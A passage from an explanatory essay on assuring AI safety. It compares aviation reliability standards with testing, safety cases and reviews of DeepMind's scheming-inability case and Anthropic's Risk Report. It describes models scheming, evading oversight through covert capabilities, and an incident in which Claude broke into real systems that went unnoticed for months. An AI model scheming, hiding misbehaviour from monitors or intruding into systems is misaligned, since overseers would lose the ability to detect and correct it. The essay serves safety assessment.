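A checker could still catch some errors, such as a dose above the published maximum or a drug that reacts badly with another on the patient's medication list. But that list may be wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby mention that Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text system, can add phrases to its transcriptions, which can produce incorrect lists of prescribed drugs in medical records. A checker using such a list could approve a dangerous combination, just as a guard on a self-driving car approves a dangerous plan if its information about the road is wrong.

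The makers could also run the model several times with small changes to the question. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest this as a test for bias, with race or gender assigned differently each time. The test reveals an error if the answers differ where they shouldn't, but it can't detect an error that all the answers share. A doctor could review each answer, but even doctors may trust the system too much or too little.

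The remaining evidence would have to come from testing. If doctors judged 4,600 randomly chosen conversations and found no dangerous advice, an assessor with a uniform prior could be 99% confident that fewer than one conversation in 1,000 contains any. Even then, a million conversations could include nearly 1,000 with dangerous advice. The product might still be safer than what patients would do without it. Lee and colleagues observe that developers often have to argue by comparison in this way, although nobody certified the human practice that serves as the baseline.

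### Why developers study the model itself

Bloomfield and Rushby call aligning opaque models (training them to behave as their developers intend) "an intractable problem". They accept that better training is useful, but not that it can make a system dependable.

Developers still have good reasons to seek evidence about the model itself. A checker in one product does not protect people who use the model elsewhere, and someone who wants to use the model to build a weapon will not install one. An improvement to the model reaches every product built on it. For open-ended work with no checker, tests of the model may provide most of the available evidence.

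Some developers now organise this evidence into safety cases for *frontier* models, the most capable general-purpose ones. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published one for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It concerns "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues aims that its developers didn't intend. The argument has two parts:

1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs both great skill at acting unnoticed and enough knowledge of its own situation.
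2. In tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these.

This kind of *inability* claim resembles a claim of perfection because it applies no matter how much people use the model, and a single demonstration of the ability disproves it.

In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six outside reviewers examined the case. They praised its clear structure and the decision to publish the tests, but found no definition of "severe harm", no statement of whether the "model" included its tools and memory, and no published hazard analysis. It was also unclear whether the "internal deployment" covered by the case meant use by a few research teams or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

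They also disputed the first part of the argument with two accidents in which nobody hid anything. CrowdStrike's faulty update cost at least $2 billion in the UK alone, which shows that one careless change with enough access can do severe damage without stealth. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. This second example is weaker because the loss was below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm.

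*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) makes the broader criticism that developers of frontier models usually argue a model is safe because they found nothing wrong when they tested the finished product. Aircraft makers also test, but they argue mainly from the decisions they made throughout the design to remove hazards.

Lee and colleagues say the difference exists because developers discover what a model can do only after training it. This is a fair reason to test late, but it doesn't excuse developers from acting earlier. Feakins and colleagues suggest, for example, changing the training to limit a model's ability to help people make weapons.

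### What the low-risk judgement rested on

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models pose little risk of catastrophe. Its section on misalignment makes eight main claims, graded in words such as "unlikely" and "somewhat likely". The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to get around the company's oversight. Several later claims depend on this one, because they count the absence of observed misbehaviour as evidence of safety, which makes sense only if the models couldn't have hidden it. Testers of the valve program also need a reliable way to recognise a failure, but they don't have to worry that the program will conceal one.

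METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reviewed this section in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low as of July, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version suggested to them that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied.

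The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it, but removed nothing.

Models' limited capability is a reasonable basis for a judgement about July 2026, but it becomes a weaker basis as models improve. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities from the results. METR still thought Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

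The evidence on automated research has changed in a similar way. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), from November, drew on far more internal data. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

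A clean record in service also offers some support. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier report on Claude Opus 4.6, it judged the risk "very low but not negligible", partly because the public had used the model for weeks without a major incident. By the even-odds rule, six weeks without a major incident give, on their own, about even odds of another six, if people keep using the model in the same way.

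### "Catastrophic" by aviation's standard

The outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety case had to define severe harm themselves, and they chose losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. The crash of a full airliner can fall in that range, so aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour for a catastrophic failure condition is a fair comparison.

Suppose people use a model for ten million hours a day, which is about the lifetime flying of the 100-aircraft fleet in the earlier example. At 10⁻⁹ per hour, the model would cause a catastrophe about every 100 days. To keep the chance below 1% a year, the rate would have to be at most

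0.01 / (365 × 10⁷) ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹² per hour

or about once in 365 billion hours.

Current evaluations can't show anything close to this. Under a uniform prior, 10,000 hours of realistic tests without a catastrophe give 99% confidence only that the catastrophe rate is below one in 2,200 hours. Even if each of Anthropic's 481 million transcripts had recorded an hour of realistic use, and none had contained a catastrophe, the upper bound on the rate would be about one in 100 million hours. Bloomfield and Rushby criticise people who speak of "existential risk" but rely on tests and "red teams" that try to provoke bad behaviour, because such a risk would call for more rigorous assurance than aircraft software.

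Developers could fairly reply that a model's bad action causes a catastrophe only if other defences also fail. If those defences stop 999 of every 1,000 dangerous actions, the model can misbehave a thousand times as often, or once in 365 million hours. That is less than four times stricter than the limit from the 481 million imaginary hours. But someone must then show that the defences work that well, even against a model that may find their weak points. The developers would also be relying on the kind of layered system that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend.

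### When recovery comes too late

Engineers can plan how to recover from failures that they can't prevent or catch in time. Bloomfield and Rushby treat recovery as a major strategy for general-purpose models, because people are still learning how to use them. A company can restore a deleted file from a backup, withdraw a faulty update or correct a wrong letter. The first failure does some harm, but engineers can learn from it what to fix.

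Recovery doesn't work if the first failure is irreversible. Nobody can take back the instructions for a biological weapon once they have spread. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that recovery is not directly suitable for systems that are "too important to fail". Anthropic also makes separate arguments about reversible and irreversible threats.

In their 2025 paper, Bloomfield and Rushby judge that existential threats from AI are remote because current technology is far from real intelligence. They prefer to focus on near-term harm from "fairly good" AI. METR's difficulty in finding tasks hard enough for Mythos 5 is a reason to be less confident in that judgement now. If the threat is closer than they think, their own standard still applies, because they write that even an improbable existential threat requires "massive assurance".

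They do think the methods of recovery can be used here to detect near misses before anything irreversible happens. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent defences to fail on the same occasion, and each fails once in 1,000 occasions. All three fail once in a billion occasions, but exactly two fail about three times in a million. The developers should therefore see about 3,000 near misses for every catastrophe, which gives them plenty of warning.

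If a common cause defeats all three defences once in 100 million occasions, catastrophes become 11 times as common while near misses hardly change. The developers would then have only about 270 warnings per catastrophe, and they couldn't detect the difference by counting near misses.

Someone also has to notice the near misses in time. One of the four incidents in which Claude broke into real systems happened in January 2026. Anthropic's first search missed the transcripts, and the company did not identify the incident until August, two months after METR evaluated the more capable Mythos 5.
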